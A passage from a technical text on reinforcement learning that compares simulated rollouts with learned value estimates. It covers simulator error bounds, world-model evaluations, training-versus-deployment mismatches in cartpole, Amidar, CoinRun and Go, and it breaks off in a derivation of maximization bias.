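A distribution of returns still leaves out the events that produced them. Ruggeri and colleagues criticise the single path for neglecting much of what can happen, and they predict the events themselves. But a separate probability for each step doesn't show which events occur in the same run. If the agent refuels in half of all runs and runs out of fuel in a quarter, we still can't tell whether it ever does both in one run. Complete rollouts contain this information, so it makes sense to keep the whole batch, count the outcomes, and show one run for each common outcome and each very bad one.

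### Cartpole and its 162 states

Cartpole, the pole-balancing task that Yau and colleagues used, has no chance in its dynamics, unlike the bridge, which fails by chance. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on top of it. Under a given policy, the starting position and speed of the cart and the starting angle and speed of the pole determine everything that follows. Every rollout from the same starting point is therefore identical, so one is enough and the sampling error is zero. Yet the belief map did not match the rollout. It spreads its visits over many states, while the rollout follows a single course.

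The agent that learned by ordinary Q-learning received one of 162 coarse states instead of the four exact numbers. To compare learning methods on equal terms, Yau and colleagues divided the pole's angle into six ranges and each of the other three quantities into three (3 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 162). All exact states within a coarse state share the same Q-values and the same belief map, so the map mixes the futures of many starting points, while the rollout begins at just one of them.

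Yau and colleagues believe the mismatch arises because cartpole is chaotic but deterministic, and the agent sees only an approximation of its starting state. A simpler system shows how this could happen. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part, so 0.2 always becomes 0.4 and 0.3 always becomes 0.6. An agent that sees only whether the number is below one half cannot tell 0.2 from 0.3, so it cannot tell which half the next number will be in. Across all starting points in the lower half, the two outcomes are equally common, so the agent can do no better than give each a probability of one half, even though the system is deterministic.

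Whether cartpole itself is chaotic turns out to depend on who is pushing. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shifted the starting state of several simulated tasks by 0.0001 and measured how quickly the two runs drifted apart. A small difference $\delta_0$ grows roughly as

$$|\delta_t| \approx |\delta_0|\,e^{\lambda t},$$

so the runs converge if the exponent $\lambda$ is negative and separate if it is positive. On two cartpole tasks, agents trained with the algorithms SAC and TD3 had negative exponents. Agents trained with Dreamer V3, which learns a world model, had slightly positive ones, and their runs kept circling within a region of high reward without settling. With no pushes at all the exponent was zero. Chaos is therefore a property of the cart and its controller together.

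All of these agents used deep networks. Yau and colleagues' agent used a controller with 162 coarse states, which may reverse its push as soon as the pole crosses the boundary between two ranges, so a tiny difference in angle can produce opposite actions. That makes chaos plausible for their agent, but they did not measure it. The map can also spread out without chaos, because even under a stable controller, runs that start at different points in the same coarse state take time to converge, and the map includes all of them until they do.

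The disagreement may not show up in the rewards. In Young and Pugeault's cartpole tasks, a small shift made no lasting difference to the rewards, even with Dreamer V3. Cartpole usually gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, so successful runs of the same length have the same return. The learned value could therefore match the rollout's return even if the map and the rollout differ on almost every state the cart will visit.

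The spread may also have causes other than the coarse view. Yau and colleagues ended episodes after 200 steps and did not discount. The agent could not observe the time step, so each map combines visits from early in an episode, when many steps remained, with visits from just before the end. The maps may also reflect earlier policies. A fairer comparison would collect the exact positions the agent reached during training within one coarse state, run a rollout from each, and average the visits. If this average resembled the belief map, the coarse view would explain most of the mismatch.

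Even then, one should not expect a perfect match. *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021) notes that a sequence of coarse observations is generally not a Markov process, because earlier observations still help to predict what comes next. A bootstrapped update ignores this information. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) gives an example in which an agent observes "left", "right" or "dark". From "left" it enters a dark room with a treasure that gives a reward of 1 per step, and from "right" it enters a dark room with a tiger and no reward. The agent cannot tell the rooms apart and is equally likely to be in either. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true value is 9 for "left" and 0 for "right". Bootstrapping gives both a value of 4.5, because it discounts the average value of "dark", which is 5. Rollouts from "left" would return 9 every time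 and show a gap of −4.5, with no randomness and no change in the environment.

*STORI* (2025), a benchmark for unpredictable environments, separates randomness in the environment from the apparent randomness caused by an agent's limited observations. It also distinguishes observations that contain the necessary information, which the agent has yet to extract, from observations that lack it. The observations in Cartpole with 162 states lack it. A larger network with the same input couldn't recover the pole's exact angle, but finer ranges would narrow it down.

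For Yau and colleagues' deep Q-learning agent, it is less clear whether the agent itself or only its belief map represented positions coarsely. According to their supplement, the Q-value network had four inputs and the belief-map network had 162. If the four inputs were the exact measurements, the agent could distinguish positions that its belief map could not. Some of the spread would then come from the method of explanation rather than from a lack of detail in the agent's inputs.

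The person running the rollouts may also have a coarse view. In one of Young and Pugeault's experiments, the starting tilt of a simulated walker's torso was changed by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The runs separated clearly after 50 steps, and their total rewards differed considerably. No sensor on a real robot is likely to be that accurate. If a team copies a robot's measured position into a simulator and runs it once, the result will be perfectly repeatable but may not match what happens. Varying the starting position within the sensors' margin of error gives a better idea of how much anyone can predict.

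## Errors in the simulator

Varying the starting position accounts for uncertainty about where the robot is, but not for errors in how the simulator moves it. Every simulator makes such errors to some degree, whether engineers wrote its rules or a program learned them from data, and a rollout carries the error from each step into the next.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a simulator slightly underestimates how far the delivery robot slides on wet paving. After one step, the simulated robot is a centimetre from where the real one would be, which hardly matters. After ten steps, it may be so close to a kerb that the policy stops it, although the real robot would have driven on. If the simulator is a world model, its training data probably contain few robots stopped beside a kerb, so its next prediction is likely to be worse than the last.

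For a fixed list of actions, *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on this growth. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error the simulator makes in a single step, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which one real step can multiply the distance between two states. After $k$ steps, the distance between the simulated and the real state is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

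With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the distance after 50 steps is at most 0.5 if $L = 1$ and at most 11.6 if $L = 1.1$. If $L = 0.9$, the distance never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout.

The value of $\epsilon$ must hold in every state the rollout visits, including the one beside the kerb. Developers usually report a model's average error on recorded data instead. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) argues that this average can't bound a rollout's error, because the error grows as actions push the state away from the region the data cover.

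### The simulation lemma

A limit on the distance between states is not yet a limit on the error in the mean return. The simulation lemma, a result by Kearns and Singh from 2002, provides one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for one policy $\pi$ that runs in two environments, here the real environment $M$ and the simulator $\tilde M$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In every state, the expected rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$. The next-state probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon_T$ in L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. Then, for every state $s$,

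$$\left|V^{\pi}_{M}(s)-V^{\pi}_{\tilde M}(s)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, correct rewards and an L1 transition error of 0.01, the simulator puts half a per cent of the probability on the wrong next states. The L1 error is twice that because it counts the misplaced probability both where it is missing and where it is surplus. At worst, the simulator moves this probability from a state worth 100, the highest possible value, to a state worth 0, which causes an error of 0.99 × 0.005 × 100 = 0.495 in the estimated value. The same can happen at every later step, and the discounted weights of all the steps add up to 100, so the total error is at most 49.5. If the rollouts average 50, the true value could be anywhere between 0.5 and 99.5.

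The lemma overstates the danger, because it lets the simulator misplace half a per cent of all runs at every step, including runs it has already misplaced. With a transition error of 0.03, the bound is 148.5, which is more than the whole range of possible values. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the two environments still agree. After $t$ steps this is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$, which leads to the bound

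$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

For the same numbers, the bound is 33.1. No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions, as a two-state example shows. The real agent earns 1 at every step for ever, so its value is 100. The simulated agent has a 0.5 per cent chance at each step of entering a state that it can't leave and where it earns nothing, so its value is 66.9.

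Errors in the predicted rewards do much less harm. In the original lemma, a reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the bound, because a wrong reward affects one step while a wrong state can affect every reward that follows. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same pattern for rollouts of a fixed length. Transition errors can make the error in the return grow with the square of the number of steps, while reward errors can make it grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

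Actual errors may be far smaller than either bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the difference between the two values as a discounted sum of one-step errors, each of which compares the value of the simulator's next states with the value of the real ones. A wrong prediction therefore adds no error if the wrong state has the same value as the right one. The delivery robot's simulator wrongly turns one crossing in ten from a success into a failure, which lowers the bridge's value by 3. Also showing the railings in the wrong colour would not change the value if the policy ignores colour.

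Errors also matter only in the states and actions the policy visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that averages the transition error over the policy's visits in the simulator. If the error of 0.01 affects only one visit in a hundred, with later visits weighted less, and the simulator is otherwise exact, this version gives a bound of 0.99, even though its constant is twice the original's.

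Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, measured how loose such bounds are. Their bound covers deterministic systems and uses distances between states instead of probabilities. They tested it on 525 combinations of an environment, a policy and a deliberately inaccurate model, and it held every time. In the median case, the bound was about 29 times the actual error in a standard control problem and about 286 times in artificial systems. But in the worst cases in both settings, the actual error was more than 99.8 per cent of the bound. A team that knows only its simulator's one-step error can't tell whether its case is typical or one of the worst.

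### Forecasting moves in Sokoban

Chung and colleagues directly tested how well rollouts predict particular agents, a question that bounds leave open. They trained four agents for 25 million steps each on Sokoban levels with four boxes. Players can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents differ in how much they plan. The researchers compared forecasts based on each agent's internal computations with forecasts based on rollouts in a learned model.

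| Agent | How it plans | Internal information used for forecasts | Rollouts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches a learned model by a fixed procedure | The line of play that the search visited most | No |
| Thinker | Has learned how to use a learned model | All the runs it simulated before moving | No |
| DRC | Has no model, but plays better with more computing time | Hidden states of its network | Yes |
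| IMPALA | Does not plan | Last convolutional layer of its network | Yes |

A separate network, the predictor, learned from up to 50,000 recorded transitions to forecast the agent's next five actions from the current state, the current action and the extra information. A forecast counted as correct only if all five actions were right. Another predictor estimated whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue tile within five steps. The tile had no effect on the game, so this measured how well a predictor can forecast events irrelevant to the agent's goal.

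The predictor got all five of MuZero's actions right 40 per cent of the time when given only the current state and action, and 87 per cent of the time when also given the plan. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The internal states of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved predictions of actions but not of the blue tile, probably because a network trained only for reward may discard information about a tile that earns none.

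Rollouts worked even better when the world model was accurate. With rollouts, forecasts for DRC and IMPALA were more accurate than plan-based forecasts for MuZero and Thinker, both for actions and for the blue tile. One rollout per state was enough, since the agents always took their most probable action and the world model was deterministic. Chung and colleagues did not try rollouts on the two planning agents because the agent would have had to plan five steps ahead at each simulated step, so the model would have had to stay accurate for ten steps instead of five.

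They then made the model worse in three ways:

- They made the network much smaller, with 32 channels per layer instead of 128. In an example they show, this model pushes a box through a wall and loses the blue tile.
- They replaced the agent's action with no action 25 per cent of the time. The deterministic model could not represent this, and its picture of the player gradually faded.
- They displayed the player up to one step away from its true position. The player then vanished from the model's predictions altogether.

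Action forecasts generally lost more accuracy when they relied on rollouts than on plans. The researchers suggest that in a poor model, the policy receives images unlike any in its training and acts differently than it would in the real game. A plan can still be good when the model is poor, because MuZero's search needs accurate predictions of reward and value but not of the whole image. Results for forecasting the blue tile were mixed, with plans better in some conditions and rollouts in others. Even a plan with the right moves does little to help forecast the tile if the model no longer represents the tile correctly.

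The comparison has some weaknesses. Plans and rollouts came from different agents, so some of the difference may be due to the agents. In the damaged conditions, the researchers trained only one agent of each type. The random replacements also especially handicap a single deterministic rollout, since only 24 per cent of five-step stretches contain no replacement. Many rollouts from a model that samples outcomes might have done better.

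The results may even overstate how useful rollouts are for explanations. The predictor was trained on real transitions, so it could learn to discount the model's typical mistakes. A customer watching a rollout of the delivery robot has not learned to do this.

### When the policy steers back

Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024), in *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, reached a much more favourable result with rollouts of 1,000 steps. Their argument depends on the difference between blind and informed policies. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) defines a blind policy as one whose next action depends on its earlier actions but not on the current state. The limit on error growth given above applies to blind policies. An informed policy chooses its actions based on the simulated state, as a trained agent normally does.

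For example, let $x_t$ be the distance from a target, which grows by a tenth per step unless the agent acts, so $x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + a_t$. Suppose the simulator adds an extra 0.01 at each step. If the agent follows a fixed list of actions, the simulated and real positions are 11.6 apart after 50 steps. If the policy instead responds to the current position with $a_t = -0.6\,x_t$, each step halves both the distance to the target and the gap left by earlier errors, so the two positions never differ by more than 0.02.

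A response can also widen the gap, by 70 per cent per step with $a_t = +0.6\,x_t$. The bound of Timor and colleagues doesn't distinguish between these two policies, since it depends on how strongly a policy responds but not in which direction. At a discount factor of 0.99, its conditions fail for both, so it gives no guarantee even for the policy that corrects the error almost completely.

Wissmann and colleagues recorded 20,000 cartpole transitions from a policy that pushed at random and dropped the pole after 22 steps on average. They trained four small networks to predict changes in the four measurements that describe the cart and pole. Under a fixed list of actions, the simulated pole drifted away from the real one, however well they had trained the model. When the policy could respond to the simulated state, the simulated pole stayed close to the real one for every model except one trained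 for a single pass over the data.

The researchers then compared two estimates of a policy's value at a discount factor of 0.99. One added up the rewards along a model rollout. The other used fitted Q evaluation, which repeatedly trains a network on recorded transitions towards the target $r_t + \gamma Q(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))$, computing the target with the latest network each time. This method bootstraps the value of a fixed policy and needs no simulator. The researchers checked both estimates against returns in the actual cartpole environment, where the largest possible value is 100.

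| Estimate | Typical error (root mean square) | Correlation with true return |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 26.1 | 0.699 |
| Model rollouts | 3.9 | 0.992 |
| Network trained on the rollout estimates | 6.4 | 0.979 |

The last row rules out limited network capacity as an explanation for the difference. The network in fitted Q evaluation had the same layout as the one in that row, so it could have represented much better values than it learned. The researchers also replaced the bootstrapped target in a Q-learning method with rollout estimates. The share of training iterations that produced an optimal policy rose from 3.8 to 23.3 per cent, although each iteration took much longer.

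### Return, route and irreversible mistakes

Cartpole is close to an ideal case for rollouts. Its physics change the state only a little at each step, so small networks can learn them from modest data. A good controller keeps returning to the same upright position, and many slightly different runs earn the same reward. This fits Young and Pugeault's finding that nearby cartpole runs converge under some trained agents. A small model error would shrink under those agents but grow under a controller that drives nearby runs apart.

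In Sokoban, if the model wrongly pushes a box into a corner, no later action can free it. The test also required the exact sequence of actions, while Wissmann and colleagues needed only the right sum of rewards. A cartpole rollout could get every push slightly out of order and still predict the return well. So a rollout mean can match the true value even if the events in the rollouts are wrong, and the customer sees those events.

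The policy also can't correct an error that its actions don't affect. If the simulated bridge fails too often, the rollouts will undervalue it however well the robot responds to what it sees. A similar problem arises when an explanation forces an alternative action for several steps. The policy can't respond to what happens during those steps, so model errors can grow uncorrected in the part of the run that the person asked about.

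The advantage over learned values also depends on the task. Fitted Q evaluation had to estimate a policy's value from data produced by a clumsy random controller, which is difficult for any method. Where the dynamics are harder to learn than the values, learned values could do better than simulation. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used single-step rollouts because its model of how app users respond to rewards for watching advertisements was already clearly worse after one or two simulated steps.

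### Long rollouts in recent world models

World models have improved considerably, but recent measurements show that their errors grow at different rates. *SmallWorlds* (2025) gave four kinds of model ten real steps and a list of actions, then had each predict the next 90 steps. MoSim, which learns equations for how a system changes, was by far the most accurate on a rotating solid body but by far the least accurate on the video game Pong. Its error started low but grew exponentially with the length of the prediction, while the errors of the other three grew more slowly. On one task, a spinning object, the error fell in later steps, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

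How a model is trained makes a large difference to its forecasts, even at a fixed size. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) compared models with 193,568 parameters each. With the usual training, the forecast stayed within a set error for 3.87 units of simulated time. Also training the model on its own rollouts extended this to 6.97 units.

These tests fix the actions in advance, so they don't measure how the model and the policy affect each other. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) checked whether that matters for programs that estimate a robot's position as it follows a path. The programs' error over 20 steps without new measurements had a rank correlation of 0.774 with the robot's error when it steered by their estimates. Their error on replayed recordings had a higher correlation, 0.923.

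For robots that steer by camera, the world model has to generate video. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) tested such models by running robot policies inside them for many consecutive segments and having human judges compare the outcomes with real recordings. Several general-purpose video models began with plausible clips but lost the camera angle or the identity of objects within 40 seconds. Some automatic quality scores were misleading. Background stability, for example, had a correlation of −0.45 with the judges' scores; a model that ignores every action and shows a still image would have a perfectly stable background.

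*PrimeSim* (2026) reports one of the closest matches so far. Eight robot policies ran from the same 300 starting states in a physics simulator and in its world model. Their success rates in the physics simulator ranged from 29.3 to 85.0 per cent, and the world model's rates differed from these by 2.8 percentage points on average and by 7.0 at most. Two independent batches of 300 runs in the same simulator would typically differ by about three points, so the average error is hardly larger than chance would produce. A weaker world model was off by 8.3 points on average and underestimated the best policy's success rate by 18.3. Because the reference was also a simulator, the experiment doesn't show how well either world model predicts a physical robot.

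Other models err in the opposite direction. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline model often showed a robot completing its task after a grasp that had failed. The line fitted to its results implies that it would assign a success rate of about 9 per cent to a policy that never succeeds. The paper's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that both of its models made tasks easier than they were on a real robot, though it used only five real runs per policy and task. An optimistic simulator is especially bad for explanations because it can produce a convincing video of the agent succeeding when the agent would fail.

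Many of these studies judge a simulator by whether it ranks policies correctly. In *PlayWorld* (2026), predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some models put two robot policies in the wrong order. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best policy, but the value gap depends on the size of the return. A simulator that added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate would correlate perfectly with reality, but every rollout mean would be wrong.

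## Differences between training and use

Simulated futures can disagree with learned values even when the simulator is exact and the agent learned perfectly, because the policy or the environment may have changed since training. In a policy mismatch, the agent chooses its actions by a different rule from the one whose value it learned. In an environment mismatch, the rule is the same but the environment differs. For example, the bridge may fail more often, the levels may be new, or another player may behave differently. The two mismatches need separate treatment, although people often call both a difference between training and test. Changing one setting in the rollouts can remove a policy mismatch, but removing an environment mismatch requires recreating the training environment.

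### The cliff with and without exploration

Sutton and Barto's cliff example involves only a policy mismatch, since the grid never changes. Suppose that the shortest path takes 13 moves, that ten of them start from squares beside the cliff, and that there is no discounting. Each move gives a reward of −1, so the Q-learning value at the start approaches −13. While exploring, the agent moves in a random direction one time in ten, and one of the four directions leads over the edge. It therefore falls from each of the ten squares with probability 0.025, giving a 22 per cent chance of falling on each attempt. A fall gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. If we ignore all other random moves, the average return is about −44.

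Rollouts with exploration would therefore show a value gap of about 31, even though the learned value of −13 is correct for always taking the best action. If the person switches exploration off, every rollout returns −13 and the gap disappears.

The agent that learned the safer path used an algorithm called SARSA, after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Its update is

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

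where $a_{t+1}$ is the action the agent really takes next, random or not. The learned values therefore include the falls, and the agent comes to prefer a detour. Suppose the detour takes 17 moves. Random moves lengthen it, so its learned value is somewhat below −17. Switching exploration off now creates a gap, because the rollouts return exactly −17 and do better than the agent learned to expect.

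Rollouts without exploration don't show why the SARSA agent takes a detour around the cliff. The agent never falls in these rollouts, so the detour looks like a waste of four moves. It learned the detour because random moves during training could send it over the edge. According to Sutton and Barto, both SARSA and Q-learning would eventually learn the shortest path if exploration were gradually reduced.

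Agents with a separate actor can have a similar mismatch. Many sample each action from the policy's probabilities during training but always take the most probable action in use. If the delivery robot's actor chooses the bridge with probability 0.6, a perfectly trained critic values the fork at 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6, but a robot that always takes the most probable action earns 7 on average.

Always taking the most probable action can also be worse than sampling. Imagine a robot in a dark room that can't tell whether the door is on its left or its right, and turns left with probability 0.51. If it samples its actions, it will eventually find the door, but if it always turns left, it will never leave a room whose door is on the right. Anyone who reports a value gap should therefore say whether the rollouts sampled actions or always took the most probable one.

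### Why the old value stays where it was

Training computes a learned value from the transitions the agent experienced. A table of Q-values stays fixed once training stops. If the bridge's failure rate then triples, the robot's estimate is still 7, and the whole change appears in the value gap.

A neural network is less rigid because it computes the value from what the agent observes, so a visible change to the bridge can alter the estimate. But the network was not trained on the new bridge, so how much the estimate changes, and in which direction, depends on what the network learned from other states. New paint might change the estimate, but a cracked beam outside the camera's view would not.

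An agent's estimates can stay out of date even if it keeps learning. If a single failure has lowered the robot's estimate for the bridge to 4.3 and the robot no longer explores, it never crosses again, so the estimate stays at 4.3 whether the bridge's true value is now 1 or has returned to 7.

### Altered boards in Amidar

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the value gap directly and called it "value estimate error". They trained deep Q-learning agents on Amidar, an Atari game where the player earns points by moving along the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They built their own version of the game so they could change the board before play began. The game is deterministic, which limits sampling error.

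Some of the test states were ones that the agent could have reached but normally would not. To produce them, the researchers let a person or another agent play the first part of the game, or made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions. Other states could never occur in the original game:

- an enemy started up to 20 steps further along its path, or between one and four enemies were missing;
- the board had an extra line segment, or between one and four segments were already filled in;
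- the player started somewhere else.

In the unaltered game, the errors were small and about equally often positive and negative. In both groups of altered states, the agent always overestimated the value. The worst results came from filled segments and new starting positions, where the agent mostly stood still and often lost without completing a segment. In one example, filling one segment cut the reward to about a tenth, though it left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level.

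An obvious objection is that the altered games may simply have been harder. To check, the researchers trained separate agents on each alteration.

| Alteration | Reward of an agent trained on it, as a share of the reward in the normal game |
|---|---|
| Extra segment | 94% |
| New starting position | 90% |
| Filled segments | 77% |
| Shifted enemy | 74% |
| Missing enemies | 14% |

Most of the altered games were clearly playable. The exception is the game with missing enemies, where even the specially trained agent did badly, so poor results there are little evidence of the effect of unfamiliarity.

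Witty and colleagues also report that the error was largest where the agent earned least, and take this as a sign that choosing good actions goes together with estimating values correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the error is the estimate minus the return. If the estimate barely changes, a lower return automatically produces a larger error. The researchers then divided each error by the reward, which exaggerates the pattern. The small errors in the normal game are better evidence, because they show that this agent does not overestimate everything.

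The alterations did not change the rules of the game, so an altered board already had a true value under the training rules, and the agent's estimate of it was wrong. In the five-part breakdown of the value gap, this is a learning error caused by missing experience, whereas a bridge that has started to fail more often is a change of environment. More varied experience helped in Amidar, where an agent that began each training game with up to 50 random actions earned almost twice as much as the standard agent on all the impossible boards. Longer training on the usual start slightly reduced performance on unfamiliar boards.

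### What the CoinRun critic had learned to value

An agent can also remain skilful in an unfamiliar setting but head for the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this in the video game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In training, the coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it.

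The agent had a separate actor and critic, so the researchers could test what each had learned. They showed the critic 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without the coin. It assigned much higher values to the end of a level than to other parts, and the coin made no discernible difference. So when the agent reaches the end wall of a level whose coin is elsewhere, the critic's estimate is about as high as if the coin were there, but a rollout from that point earns nothing if the agent doesn't go back for the coin.

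The agent's actor had learned to move right, while its critic had learned to value the end wall. Both rules fit the training levels equally well, so Langosco and colleagues tested which one the agent followed by making the wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed it should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, which suggests that it was not running right because the critic valued the wall.

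Placing the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of training levels made the agent miss it far less often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the right-most fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

However, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a few such levels don't guarantee success. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and the coin is in an unusual place in one training level out of 100. A policy that ignores the coin then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce this policy, which could lose almost all of the available return if the coin were always in an unusual place. The theorem shows that this can happen but not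 how often it does, so it is compatible with the large effect that 2 per cent of such levels had in CoinRun.

The paper's remedy is to keep choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy. If training came within 0.01 of the ideal result by this standard, the agent's average would be within 0.01 of the best average for any mixture of the available levels. Existing methods only approximate this. In the experiments, agents trained with these methods learned the wrong goal less often than agents trained on randomly selected levels, but they sometimes still learned it.

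Recent work suggests that an unreliable critic can also damage the policy it trains. In *WCM* (2026), robot policies trained with a standard method first improved and then got worse on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers fixed the critic's output at zero, the policy did better on unfamiliar tasks than a standard policy with similar skill on familiar ones. They suggest that the critic may have fitted the training tasks too closely. The critic's design also matters. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that, for training language models, a generative critic was only modestly more accurate than a standard one on the training problems, but its squared error was less than half as large on a set of harder mathematics problems.

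### Preferences that outlast their training

Langosco and colleagues discovered how the CoinRun agent behaved by running it in altered levels. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did the same on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, then trained most of them to find another object. The test mazes contained two objects, a choice no agent had faced during training in this experiment. Running each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects took almost three million rollouts.

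The agents chose fairly consistently. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that no longer brought reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned much less about the second goal's new feature. Swapping the two stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

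These scores summarise what the agents did, so any other agent that made the same choices would get the same scores. To explain where the preferences came from, Brown and Young had to use the training history. They built a simple model of how each training stage strengthens or weakens a few hidden quantities. The model predicted the agents' choices well, including choices after types of training it had not been fitted to. Rollouts alone could show that an agent prefers crosses, but not that it was once rewarded for reaching them.

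### A lost game at 99 per cent

When other agents are present, their behaviour is part of the environment, so a new opponent changes the environment. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The opponent was not a strong player in general, since it lost to human amateurs.

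In the games KataGo lost, its estimated probability of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the decisive loss. In some games the estimate swung wildly before settling. On average, the error of these estimates came close to its usual level only when 40 to 50 moves remained. The opponent's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly. They came from a network trained on games against KataGo, the same kind of game in which it was being used.

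KataGo's value network learned from games that the program played against itself. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), it was trained to predict who actually won, so the large errors need not come from bootstrapping. An estimate of 99 per cent means that KataGo should almost always win from this position against a player like itself. That might have been roughly right, since a copy of KataGo could have missed the same winning move. Rollouts in which KataGo played both sides would then have agreed with the estimate, and both would have been wrong about the real game. The simulator has to include the real opponent to describe that game.

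### When a mismatch does no harm

A mismatch between training and use does not always lower the agent's returns. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) compared agents trained in a noisy game with agents trained in the same game without noise, and tested both in the noisy version. The name comes from tennis, where players may master the basics better by practising indoors, away from the wind. The researchers built 60 variants of simple Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout games. They added noise by slightly changing the probabilities of the next states, which made some normally impossible events possible. They trained tabular Q-learning and SARSA agents for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over 500 agents.

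In many of the variants, agents trained without noise did better in the noisy test than agents trained with that noise. The same happened with more meaningful changes. For example, agents trained against ghosts that moved at random did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

The effect tended to appear when both agents had explored much the same states and actions, and to disappear when each had explored many that the other had not. The researchers report correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between this difference in exploration and the gap in reward. With the reward gap as they define it, the correlations should be negative, so either the definition or the sign is probably wrong. They note that they tested only Atari games and that the effect may not extend to deep networks, although a supplement includes some results for such networks.

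The study compares returns and does not report whether the learned values were right, but the delivery robot shows that an agent can earn a higher return than another even when its value for the action it takes is less accurate. Suppose one robot trained on a bridge that never failed and learned a value of 10 for crossing it. The real bridge fails one time in ten, so the robot earns 7 on average, 3 less than the value it learned, but crossing is still the best choice. A second robot trained on the real bridge, had one failure late in training, and ended with an estimate of 4.3 for crossing. It takes the road instead and earns 6, exactly the value it learned for the road.

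### What happens and why the robot chose it

Suppose the bridge has deteriorated since the robot was trained. A customer who wants to know what will happen to a parcel needs rollouts on the bridge as it is now, because the value learned in training would be a misleading forecast.

A customer who wants to know why the robot chose the bridge needs the old learned value of 7. A robot with a fixed table of Q-values still takes the bridge if engineers repair it or let it decay further, but it takes the road if they lower the bridge's learned value to 5, even if the bridge is now perfect. The bridge's present failure rate therefore can't be the reason for the choice. Someone who saw only the rollouts might conclude that the robot favors risky routes, although it learned its values when crossing the bridge was the better choice.

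This argument needs care when applied to actor-critic agents, because the critic's value does not explain what the actor does, as the permeable wall in CoinRun showed. The actor's behavior has to be explained by the actor itself and the experience it was trained on.

A deep Q-network's values do determine its actions, but in an unfamiliar state they aren't based on experience of that state. The Amidar agent stood still on an altered board because its network gave standing still the highest value. The network had learned that value from other boards, and a full explanation would have to identify which ones.

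## Systematic errors in learned values

A learned value can be wrong even for a state the agent has visited thousands of times in an unchanging environment. This is the learning error in the breakdown of the value gap. Chance in training can make an estimate too high or too low, but several widely used training methods bias estimates in a predictable direction. A team that knows how an agent was trained can therefore often guess the direction of this error before running any rollouts.

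### The largest of several noisy estimates

Suppose an agent has five actions, all worth exactly 0. Its estimate for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the largest of the five is not, because it falls below 0 only if all five errors are negative, which happens one time in 32. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a single error is below $x$, and $\varphi(x)$ the corresponding density. The largest error is then below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^5$, and its expected value is

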